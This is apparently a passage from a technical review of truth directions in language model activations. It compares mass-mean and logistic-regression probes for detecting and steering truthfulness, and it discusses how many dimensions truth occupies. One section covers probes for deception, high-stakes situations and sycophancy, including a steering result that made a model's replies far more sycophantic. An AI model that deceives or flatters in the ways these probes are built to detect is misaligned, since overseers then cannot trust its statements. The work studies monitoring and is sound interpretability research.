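One possible explanation comes from the earlier two-dimensional example, in which truth lies along the first axis and a second feature overlaps with it. The mass-mean shift there is $(2, 0)$, which moves the average false activation exactly onto the average true one. Logistic regression approaches the whitened direction, which is proportional to $(1.424, -0.768)$ and becomes a shift of about $(1.55, -0.84)$ after Marks and Tegmark's scaling.

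Suppose that some later part of the model responds to a weighted sum $u \cdot x$ of the activation's coordinates. Call it a linear reader. Replacing the average false activation with the average true one changes its score by $u \cdot \theta$. A shift $v$ changes it by $u \cdot v$, so the share of the normal change that the shift produces is

$$\frac{u \cdot v}{u \cdot \theta}.$$

For the mass-mean shift, $v = \theta$ and the share is 1 for every reader. For the classifier's shift, it depends on what the reader responds to:

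| The reader responds to | Change from the mass-mean shift | Change from the classifier's shift | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first axis, (1, 0) | 2.00 | 1.55 | 77% |
| The second feature's direction, (0.6, 0.8) | 1.20 | 0.26 | 22% |
| The whitened direction, (0.88, −0.47) | 1.76 | 1.76 | 100% |
| (0.6, −0.8) | 1.20 | 1.60 | 133% |

Under the scaling rule, the classifier's shift changes the classifier's own score by the normal difference between true and false statements, but it changes most other readouts of the activations by more or less than normal. Experimenters rarely know which readouts the later layers use, and only the mass-mean shift works without that knowledge.

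When the reader responds along $\theta$ itself, the share is $\cos^2\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the classifier's shift and $\theta$. This is because the shift is $\cos\varphi$ times as long as $\theta$, and only a fraction $\cos\varphi$ of that length points along $\theta$. To explain the false-to-true ratios this way, the angles would have to be between about 51 and 66 degrees in the 13B model and between 13 and 30 degrees in the 70B model.

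These figures are rough because the effects are measured in probabilities and the directions come from different datasets than the test statements. Herbster and colleagues found angles of the smaller size for honesty. The explanation gives no reason for the angle to shrink as the model grows. Measuring the angle in both LLaMA-2 models would be an easy test.

### Comparing directions at an equal side effect

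The scaling rule puts the classifier at a disadvantage. Its direction is 66 degrees from the mass-mean direction, so its shift is only 41% as long, and a longer shift would have a larger effect. A fairer comparison might use the longest shift in each direction that doesn't disturb the model's other behaviour.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, made this comparison in three instruction-tuned models. They also tested directions between the two extremes, using the family

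$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\theta.$$

When $\lambda$ is very large, the covariance $\Sigma$ has little effect and $w_\lambda$ points along the mean difference. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the correction for within-class spread grows and $w_\lambda$ turns towards a classifier's weights. Sadeghi and Becker measured $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance of a coordinate.

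The directions came from one part of TruthfulQA, and the tests used the rest. The steering effect was the change in the log-likelihood margin between the true answer and the most likely false one. The side effect was how much steering changed the model's next-word predictions after 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. The comparison held this side effect at the same small level for every direction.

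The best detectors lay near $\lambda = \tau$, with an AUROC of 0.96 or 0.97. At $\lambda = \tau$, the direction moved the answer margin only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. Moving along the family towards the mean difference made the directions worse detectors and, for most of the way, better at steering. So the scaling rule cannot fully explain the mass-mean direction's advantage.

Sadeghi and Becker also tested an explanation close to the one above. If the model responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference, the effect of $w_\lambda$ relative to that of $\theta$ should be

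$$\frac{S(\lambda)}{S(\theta)} \approx \frac{a_\lambda}{a_\theta}\cos(w_\lambda, \theta),$$

where $a$ is the strength at which each direction reaches the permitted side effect. Across truthfulness and sentiment, the detectors at $\lambda = \tau$ had a cosine of 0.25–0.46 with the mean difference. They could push 1.3–1.5 times as hard, which was not enough to make up for pointing elsewhere. For truthfulness, the measured effects and the predictions (in brackets) were:

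| Model | $\lambda = \tau$ | $\lambda = 10\tau$ | $\lambda = 100\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.21 (0.38) | 0.74 (0.74) | 1.00 (0.96) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.25 (0.33) | 0.80 (0.79) | 1.12 (1.11) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.64 (0.33) | 1.07 (0.53) | 1.03 (0.58) |

The prediction works well in LLaMA and Qwen, though it overstates the effect of the best detectors. In Gemma it is too low throughout. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large component of Gemma's mean difference that neither detects truthfulness nor steers it, which makes the cosine with $\theta$ understate how much of a push is useful.

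The clearest exception also came from Gemma. When Sadeghi and Becker removed an instruction from the steering prompts to match the texts used to compute the directions, the effect of Gemma's mean difference fell from 0.56 to 0.19. The direction at $\lambda = \tau$ then steered 1.3 times as strongly as the mean difference. The mean difference was no longer among the best steering directions, although they were still closer to it than the best detectors were.

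For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27–56% better than the mean difference in all three models. This resembles Tanyel and Ayvaz's finding that directions between the mean difference and the gradient have the largest effects. With matching texts, the gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third, so it came partly from the prompts.

These pushes were small. For truthfulness, the mean difference changed the margin by 0.33 to 0.60, which multiplies the odds of the true answer against the false one by 1.4 to 1.8. The truthfulness results also all come from TruthfulQA, so they don't show whether the ranking would hold for a direction learned on other data, which is what Marks and Tegmark tested.

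### An experiment in which the mean difference comes last

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) find the reverse ranking in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. They intervened in 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They stop each statement just before the word that makes it true or false, so in "The city of Riga is in Latvia" they change the activation over "in". Marks and Tegmark instead shift activations over a finished statement and then ask the model whether it is true.

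"Mass-Mean Probing and Causal Intervention" measures how adding or subtracting a direction changes the log probability of the correct continuation and of a random continuation with the same number of tokens. The random continuation is a control, because the intervention might make many words more or less likely without affecting truth in particular.

Each statement therefore gives four measurements, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad fit them with

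$$\Delta = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C + \beta_2 P + \beta_3 CP + \varepsilon,$$

where $C$ is 1 for the correct continuation and 0 for the random one, and $P$ is 1 when they add the direction and 0 when they subtract it. The coefficient that matters is $\beta_3$, the interaction:

$$\beta_3 = (\Delta_{\text{correct}}^{+} - \Delta_{\text{correct}}^{-}) - (\Delta_{\text{random}}^{+} - \Delta_{\text{random}}^{-}).$$

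As an invented example, suppose adding the direction raises the log probability of "Latvia" by 0.30 and that of a random word by 0.10. Subtracting it lowers them by 0.20 and 0.05. The interaction is then $0.50 - 0.15 = 0.35$. To compare models and datasets, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad divide the interaction by $\hat\sigma$, the standard deviation of the fit's residuals, and take the absolute value. If $\hat\sigma$ is 0.70, the score is $|0.35/0.70| = 0.50$.

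They call $|\beta_3/\hat\sigma|$ the normalised interaction effect and abbreviate it to NIE, which Marks and Tegmark use for the normalised indirect effect. These are different measures, and their values cannot be compared. A normalised indirect effect of 0.5 means that a shift closed half the gap between true and false statements, while a normalised interaction effect of 0.5 means that the extra change for correct words was half as large as the unexplained variation.

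Pooled over the 48 combinations of model and dataset, the scores at the strongest push were:

| Direction | Normalised interaction effect |
|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.155 |
| TTPD, the method of Bürger and colleagues | 0.411 |
| sAwMIL, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe | 0.439 |

A support vector machine, another linear classifier, ranked between the mean difference and TTPD. The probe sAwMIL learns from all the tokens of a statement and allows for statements that are neither true nor false.

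### Why the rankings might disagree

In Marks and Tegmark's experiment, the shift only has to change how the model treats a claim it has already read. In the other experiment, the shift comes before the decisive word, when there is not yet a claim to judge. A shift towards "true" at that point doesn't supply the country Riga is in, so it can help only if the model already has that fact and something in the later layers makes it rely on facts more. A direction could therefore work well in the first experiment and badly in the second.

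The intervention is also applied at an unusual place for the mean difference, which Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad computed from the last token of complete statements. The guarantee for linear readers holds at the token where the averages were taken. At "in", the activations cannot yet reflect the word that will make the statement true or false, so there is no average false activation for the shift to move to an average true one. sAwMIL's training, by contrast, includes tokens from before the decisive word, as examples that do not carry the signal.

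But TTPD also learned from last tokens, and it scored 0.411, more than twice the mean difference's 0.155. TTPD's general truth direction is parallel to the mean difference when the data contain equal numbers of true and false statements of each polarity. These datasets very nearly do, so a better truth direction is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap might come from the separate polarity direction that TTPD uses, or from the length of the vectors. Steering with TTPD's general direction alone, scaled to the length of the mean difference, would show which.

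The scores also measure different things. The newer one, from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, has the advantage of subtracting the effect on a random continuation, which removes any general disturbance, whereas Marks and Tegmark's score could include a simple increase in the probability of the word "TRUE". But the newer score is also divided by the unexplained variation, which lowers it for a direction whose effect varies a lot between statements, even if the average effect is large. It also uses the absolute value, so a direction that made correct words less likely would score as well as one that made them more likely.

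The results therefore conflict less than the rankings suggest. Marks and Tegmark's result favours using the mean difference to change a model's verdict on a finished statement, while Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's is evidence against using it to change which fact the model produces next. However, the mean difference did well in Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, which also tested answers rather than verdicts. They applied the direction throughout the answer instead of at a single token before it, and they compared the true answer with plausible false ones instead of random words. Testing the same set of directions in all three experimental designs would do more to resolve the conflict than testing more models in any one of them.

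### General directions and specific ones

Choosing between a general truth direction and one for a single domain raises a similar problem. Ying and colleagues, who had isolated both kinds by repeatedly removing directions from the activations, tested them on 1,024 factual questions from a checked version of the SimpleQA benchmark. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

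$$\log P(\text{correct answer}) - \log P(\text{wrong answer})$$

before and after adding a multiple of the direction at layer 15 of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These changes are small, multiplying the odds of the correct answer by 1.05 and 0.93 respectively. They grew to about +0.10 and −0.11 on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. The domain-specific directions that helped mainly made the wrong answer less likely, while the general direction made both answers more likely, but the wrong one more so. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the pushes changed the model's confidence but did not reliably flip its answers.

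General directions may be good enough for monitoring a model, while steering may need domain-specific ones. If a general direction is only a sum of specific ones, the model might use just the specific ones.

Two details of the experiment make this conclusion fragile. The first is the sign of the push. Ying and colleagues multiplied every direction by −2, but they do not say which end of a direction stands for truth. If the positive end stands for deception, as in many lie detectors, the push was towards truth and their interpretation holds. If the positive end stands for truth, the domain-specific directions improved the answers when pushed towards falsehood. For small pushes, reversing the sign should roughly reverse the effects, which would make the general direction the helpful one. Repeating the experiment with +2 would test this.

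The paper also gives two different counts of the directions. It first describes 14 domain-specific directions and one general one, but the next sentence lists 5 domain-specific and 10 general ones. The discrepancy matters because an average over 14 directions is different evidence from an average over 5, and a result from one general direction is different evidence from results from ten.

The test also favoured specific directions. SimpleQA asks about facts, and several of the training sets were factual statements, while the general direction also had to cover sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy reduced the difference more than the general one, which suggests that the mismatch with factual questions matters more than generality. All these directions are also weights from logistic regression, the method that steered poorly for Marks and Tegmark. In their experiment, a more general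 mass-mean direction, computed from cities and negated cities together, steered better than one from cities alone. Future work could test whether a mass-mean direction pooled over all of Ying and colleagues' domains also lowers the difference.

### Good detectors that steer badly

Some studies of fabricated answers report a larger gap between detection and steering, in which a direction detects fabrication almost perfectly but steering with it shifts the output the wrong way or not at all. These studies use questions the model cannot answer rather than true and false statements, so they are only indirect evidence about truth directions.

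*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 2-2B on questions about real entities and invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. The mean difference between the two groups separated them perfectly. Adding it made the model decline to answer less often and fabricate more, although it should have made the model decline more often. Galeone and colleagues also built a refusal direction from the output weights for words such as "cannot", and its cosine with the mean difference was −0.06. If the late layers pass this signal to the output almost unchanged, the formula for linear readers predicts roughly this result, because adding the mean difference would have no effect on refusal or slightly reduce it.

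The direction that perfectly separated real from invented entities may partly reflect how odd the names look. Galeone and colleagues used 50 entities of each kind, and invented names are unusual strings. The length of a name's input vector, before the model has computed anything, was enough to classify 83% of them correctly. If the direction does partly reflect odd names, pushing the model along it is a poor way to make it admit ignorance.

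Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, pushed Qwen3-1.7B's activations along a direction associated with whether its upcoming answer would be correct. Few answers changed, and the changes depended on the size of the push, not its sign. Pushing along a refusal direction had a much larger effect. With a push about 0.9 times the activation's length, the model began its answers with refusal words on 97% of 30 questions it had previously answered wrongly, although only 30% of the full answers were refusals.

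The correctness direction failed to steer, but it also barely detected correctness, so it is weak evidence that a good detector can fail to steer. Its probe was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier given just the question's wording, subject and expected difficulty, a difference within the noise. A direction also cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. In Kazei's more relevant comparison of refusal directions, the probe's direction needed about twice as strong a push as a direction taken from a learned dictionary of the model's features, and directions that separated the classes better did not consistently steer more strongly. With 30 questions in each condition, only large differences are reliable.

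Separation is still relevant to steering. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) steered Llama-2-7B-Chat along mean differences for 36 behaviours and traits, and found that steering was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were better separated along the mean difference. This is compatible with the results of Sadeghi and Becker, who held the concept fixed and varied the direction. Separation along the mean difference may help predict whether a behaviour can be steered at all, even if changing the direction to increase separation makes the steering worse.

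*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to Marks and Tegmark's comparison. Bajwa and Poesio compared mass-mean and logistic regression directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy. They also tried a logistic probe that learns which tokens to attend to. The model read a transcript and judged whether the behaviour was present, while they shifted the transcript's activations. They used Marks and Tegmark's scaling and formula for the effect, but replaced "TRUE" and "FALSE" with "YES" and "NO".

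For high-stakes situations, shifting along the mass-mean direction by twice the class gap had an effect of 1.34 on conversations unlike the training data, compared with 0.68 for the attention probe and 0.32 for ordinary logistic regression. Logistic regression was nevertheless the best detector. The mass-mean direction also had the largest effect for deception, but the effects were much smaller. A shift of one class gap had an effect of 0.13 on role-played lies, and even a shift of twice the gap had an effect of only 0.05 on another set of lies.

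Sycophancy was an exception to this pattern. The attention probe steered best, and a mass-mean shift of one class gap moved the model's judgement the wrong way, with an effect of −0.92 on arithmetic questions. Bajwa and Poesio attribute this partly to the data. The sycophantic and candid replies shared a template and usually differed only in the last word, so averaging over the whole reply to compute the mass-mean direction diluted the difference. The attention probe had learned to put most of its weight on the last word. A mass-mean direction computed at that word might have done better, but they did not steer with one. They also chose the layers using mass-mean directions, which gave that method a slight advantage throughout.

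Bajwa and Poesio then let the steered model write its own replies and had another model rate them. The ratings outside the training distribution hardly changed for deception or high-stakes situations, whichever direction they used. But the mass-mean shift that had lowered the model's judgement of sycophancy raised the sycophancy rating of its replies from about 1 to 9.4 out of 10, while their coherence fell to 4.2.

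## One truth direction or several

A mass-mean probe returns one direction even if the model represents truth along five, or if the labels are random. The method therefore cannot test whether a single subspace separates true from false statements across many subjects, which is the view that *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* starts from.

The number of truth directions also depends on whether we count the dimensions that help a classifier, the dimensions along which an intervention changes the model's answers, or the truth values that the model distinguishes. In the earlier two-dimensional example, truth lies along a single direction, but a classifier does better with two because the second helps it correct for noise.

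### Dimensions that help a classifier

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted the dimensions that represent the correctness of answers, rather than the truth of statements, in 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model TruthfulQA questions, each followed by a correct or incorrect answer, and applied the probe to the activation at the last token. On questions left out of training, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97.

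To vary the number of dimensions, they used partial least squares (PLS), which chooses directions one at a time for their covariance with the labels. With two classes, the direction with the greatest covariance is the mean difference. The one-dimensional version is therefore a mass-mean probe, computed after rescaling every coordinate to the same variance. These are the AUROCs for five of the models:

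| Model | 1 dimension | 2 dimensions | Best | 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.750 | 0.758 (3 dimensions) | 0.621 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.847 | 0.886 | 0.895 (4) | 0.813 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.828 | 0.882 | 0.896 (5) | 0.843 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.895 | 0.931 | 0.931 (2) | 0.890 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.951 (2) | 0.939 |

All 11 models did best with two to eight dimensions, which raised AUROC by 0.02 to 0.07 over one dimension. A linear probe in an eight-dimensional subspace still computes a single weighted sum for each activation, so it uses one direction, and the extra dimensions only make a better direction available. The gain therefore doesn't show that the models have two to eight truth features. In the two-dimensional example, only one direction carries truth, yet AUROC rises from 0.82 with the mean difference to 0.88 with the best classifier, almost the same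 rise as in Qwen2-7B.

Cho and colleagues take the decline at 32 dimensions as evidence that correctness is not spread over many directions. But with limited data, later PLS directions increasingly fit chance patterns in the training labels, so the best number of dimensions depends on the amount of data as well as the model. For Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA, the best number changed from 5 to 12 when they ran the test with different settings, although 8 did about as well as 12.

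Their results on simple classifiers are more encouraging for mass-mean probing. In nine models, they classified each answer by whether its activation was closer to the average for correct or incorrect answers. In eight PLS dimensions, this matched a trained linear probe to within 0.02 AUROC. Giving each class two or three centres instead of one made the results worse in Qwen2-7B, and allowing the classes different covariances improved them by only 0.01. Correct and incorrect answers therefore seem to form one cluster each, and the clusters differ mainly in their averages, which is the difference a mass-mean probe measures.

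The mean difference had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.91 in these models without PLS, and 0.78 to 0.94 in eight PLS dimensions. PLS makes its coordinates uncorrelated, so measuring distances in them partly corrects for noise, as whitening does. In the two-dimensional example, the same procedure turns the direction 23 degrees away from truth, most of the way to the 28 degrees that whitening produces.

In GPT-2, a few very large coordinates dominated the mean difference, so it had an AUROC of only 0.47 before the researchers rescaled the coordinates. Rescaling made little difference in the four other models they compared. Averages need few labels. With 25 labelled examples, the distance rule had an AUROC of 0.78 in Qwen2-7B, and with 400 it had 0.91, slightly above logistic regression's 0.89.

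These figures all come from answers the researchers supplied. When Qwen2-7B chose its own answers to multiple-choice commonsense questions, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.69.

### Unfamiliar facts and mixed data

Vicidomini, an independent researcher working alone on 14 small models, compared a single axis with a full logistic regression probe on facts of different kinds. The axis is the main direction of difference within pairs of true and false statements. These are the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

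| Facts | Single axis | Full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs of less familiar facts | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs mixed with TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The model could complete only 32% of the less familiar facts correctly. These facts lowered the scores of both classifiers by similar amounts, and the gap between them grew by only 0.011, which is less than the sampling error. These results give little support to Vicidomini's conclusion that truth takes up more dimensions when the model does not know the facts.

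The comparison across models is also inconclusive. Vicidomini reports that within each model family, the gap shrinks as the share of known facts rises. The two Llama-3.2 models fit this pattern, but the Gemma and Granite models do not. The Gemma model with the slightly lower share of known facts had a much smaller gap than the other (0.007 against 0.098), and the Granite model with the higher share had a slightly larger gap.

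Mixing the datasets had a much clearer effect. A single axis has to work for every kind of fact at once, while the full probe can combine several directions for a better compromise. Vicidomini's axis depends on how large the differences within each pair are, not on which statement is true, so it followed the polarity direction when the data mixed affirmative and negated statements. A mass-mean direction might be affected less, because averaging would cancel differences that change sign from one kind of fact to another.

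The result also depends on which token is read. When Vicidomini left out the final full stop, the average gap across six models fell from 0.094 to 0.016, which made truth look almost one-dimensional. But the last token was then the answer word itself, a problem that reading at the full stop avoids.

Cho and colleagues also found that probes trained only on TruthfulQA generalized poorly, with an average AUROC of 0.39–0.66 on three other datasets. When they trained probes on several datasets and tested them on a held-out one, the average rose to 0.73–0.91 in five instruction-tuned models, but only to 0.50–0.56 in three GPT-2 models. The GPT-2 models are smaller and not instruction-tuned, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters. The gain from joint training is consistent with the general and domain-specific directions that Ying and colleagues found.

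On HaluEval, a collection of fabricated answers, the TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, while probes trained on HaluEval scored about 0.98 or higher. An unrelated direction should score about 0.5, so Qwen2-7B's 0.24 is a clear reversal, although Cho and colleagues describe the two directions as essentially orthogonal because their cosine is only 0.08. The TruthfulQA probe had probably picked up some other feature that goes with correct answers in one dataset and incorrect answers in the other.

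### Dimensions that change the answer

A classifier may use dimensions that the model doesn't use, so Cho and colleagues also added the probe's weight vector to every token at one layer while the model answered 617 TruthfulQA questions. In Qwen2-7B, the share of wrong answers was 61% with the strongest push towards "incorrect" and 52% with the strongest push towards "correct", a difference of 9.1 percentage points. Adding a random direction changed this share by less than one point.

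The effect ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points across six models. The smallest effect, in Gemma-2-2B, is hard to distinguish from noise because a control direction perpendicular to the probe changed that model's error rate by 4.5 points the other way. The scoring was also crude, since it counted an answer as correct if it shared more words with the correct reference answers than with the incorrect ones.

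Neither steering along one direction nor erasing it can show how many directions the model uses. Cho and colleagues removed one direction from the activations of five models, and a probe then performed at chance. Belrose and colleagues proved that removing one direction is always enough to do this when there are two classes, so the result would be the same whether the model used one direction or eight. When Cho and colleagues instead removed the weights of one trained probe after another, probes still reached an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.75 after 32 removals.

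They estimated the number of causal dimensions with DAS, the trained form of patching, which can overstate effects. They used it to reverse a prediction by swapping activations between correct and incorrect answers. This worked best with one to five dimensions in the five models tested, and they conclude that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect.

That conclusion goes too far because the prediction came from a classifier trained on stored activations, not from the language model. The result puts a bound on how many dimensions the classifier needs, but it doesn't show how many the model uses. Even for the classifier, one dimension came within about 0.01 AUROC of the best result in every model.

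Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, measured the model's own answers. They looked for a cone, which is the set of all directions we can make by adding non-negative multiples of a few perpendicular vectors $v_1, \dots, v_k$:

$$v = \lambda_1 v_1 + \dots + \lambda_k v_k, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

Every direction in a truth cone should affect the model's judgement in the same way. The model reads a simple statement about a city, a chemical symbol or an animal and answers "Yes" or "No". Yu and colleagues trained the vectors to meet three goals:

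- Adding the direction should make the model answer "Yes" to a false statement.
- Removing it from every token and layer should make the model answer "No" to a true one.
- The model's replies to unrelated instructions should stay nearly the same.

They then drew 64 random directions from each cone and measured how often the answers switched:

| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
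| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

Yu and colleagues found that a single direction, which they call the mean difference, switched almost every answer. In the three larger models, nearly every direction in a five-dimensional cone did the same. They infer that at least five dimensions mediate truth in some of these models. The directions changed unrelated replies only slightly, so they did not switch answers simply by damaging the model.

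However, such a cone can exist even if the model reads truth along only one direction. Suppose the later layers respond to a single direction $u$. We can choose five perpendicular vectors that each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.45$ with $u$. Every direction in their cone then has a cosine of at least 0.45 with $u$, so adding it pushes the answer towards "Yes". Making the added vector at most about 2.2 times as long compensates for the imperfect angle. Successful interventions along these directions therefore don't show that truth has five dimensions.

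The results of removing a direction are harder to explain this way, because removing one of the five vectors would remove only a fifth of a signal along $u$. But doing so also removes whatever all statements have in common along that vector, which could push every answer towards "No". The paper defines the switching rate for removal as the share of truthful answers that become untruthful, so a model that answered "No" to every true statement would score 100%. Yu and colleagues could test for this by replacing the component with its average over all statements instead of setting it to zero. If the model still answered "Yes" to true statements, it was not using the removed direction to judge them.

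They also report that only one vector in each cone overlaps with the mean difference, with a cosine of about 0.12 to 0.23 in Gemma-2-9B. They take this as confirmation that the mean difference captures just one part of truth. The cosines of the other vectors are around $10^{-9}$, while unrelated directions in this model would typically have cosines of about 0.02, so the search procedure itself probably kept the other vectors perpendicular to the mean difference.

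### Statements that are neither true nor false

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that some statements are neither true nor false for a model. They define a statement as true for a model if the model's knowledge sufficiently supports it, false if that knowledge sufficiently supports its negation, and neither if both lack support. To represent things a model could not have learned, they generated thousands of statements about invented cities, medicines and words. They argue that a model has no basis for treating "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" as true or false, because neither place exists.

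A probe trained only on true and false statements has to score invented statements on the same single axis. To address this, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad let the mean-difference probe and two other two-class probes abstain when a score did not clearly fit either class, but the probes still often confidently labelled invented statements as true or false. A score in the middle of the axis is therefore not a reliable sign that the model lacks the information. Probes trained on true, false and invented statements did much better, including an ordinary support vector machine that read only the last token.

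They also trained one probe to separate true statements from everything else and another to separate false statements from everything else. They argue that if truth and falsehood were exact opposites, the two directions would be too. They measured this with the effective rank of the pair, which is 1 when both directions lie on one line and 2 when they are perpendicular. It averaged 1.73 for the support vector machine and 1.93 for their own probe. If the directions have equal length and the effective rank follows the usual entropy formula, these values correspond to angles of about 145 and 120 degrees, while exact opposites would be 180 degrees apart.

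But a third class can produce such angles even when true and false statements lie at opposite ends of one axis. Suppose that the average activations are $(1, 0)$ for true statements, $(-1, 0)$ for false ones and $(0, \sqrt3)$ for invented ones, so that all three are equally far apart. Subtracting the average of the other two classes from each gives

$$\theta_{\text{true}} = (1.5,\,-0.87), \qquad \theta_{\text{false}} = (-1.5,\,-0.87).$$

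In this example, the angle between these directions is exactly 120 degrees, even though the mean difference between true and false statements lies along the axis that joins them. The reported angles are therefore good evidence that invented statements differ from the others along a separate dimension, but weak evidence that truth and falsehood are not opposites.

It is also unclear what the third class represents. As with the invented entities that Galeone and colleagues used, a probe may be detecting only that the names look odd. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared invented statements with statements from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". They retrained probes with one group relabelled as true, and separately put 100 statements from one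 group before a question. They counted how many real facts the probe or the model stopped accepting. Across 21 models, the invented statements were generally more disruptive than the fictional ones, so statements that are neither true nor false don't all have the same effect.

A three-class probe can still be useful. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used one to distinguish belief, disbelief and suspended belief in 12 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They put "Given" and another statement that the model did not reject before a claim, and measured how often support for the claim survived. In 83% of model-subject combinations, among claims with similar support without the added statement, the less stable ones moved more when a user repeatedly challenged them.

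The mean difference remains a reasonable summary when the model knows the facts in both classes, and it can tolerate some that the model doesn't know. Suppose that a share $q$ of both the true and the false statements is unknown to the model, and that the unknown ones have the same average activation $n$ whatever their label. If $k^+$ and $k^-$ are the averages for known true and false statements, then

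$$\theta = \big[(1-q)k^+ + qn\big] - \big[(1-q)k^- + qn\big] = (1-q)(k^+ - k^-).$$

The unknown statements shorten the vector without changing its direction. They would also make any classifier less accurate, which may be all that happened with Vicidomini's less familiar facts. If one class contains more unknown statements than the other, $n$ no longer cancels and the direction partly measures familiarity. A researcher can guard against this by first asking the model to complete each fact and leaving out those it gets wrong. This protects the direction, but the resulting probe will still score a statement about Staakess.
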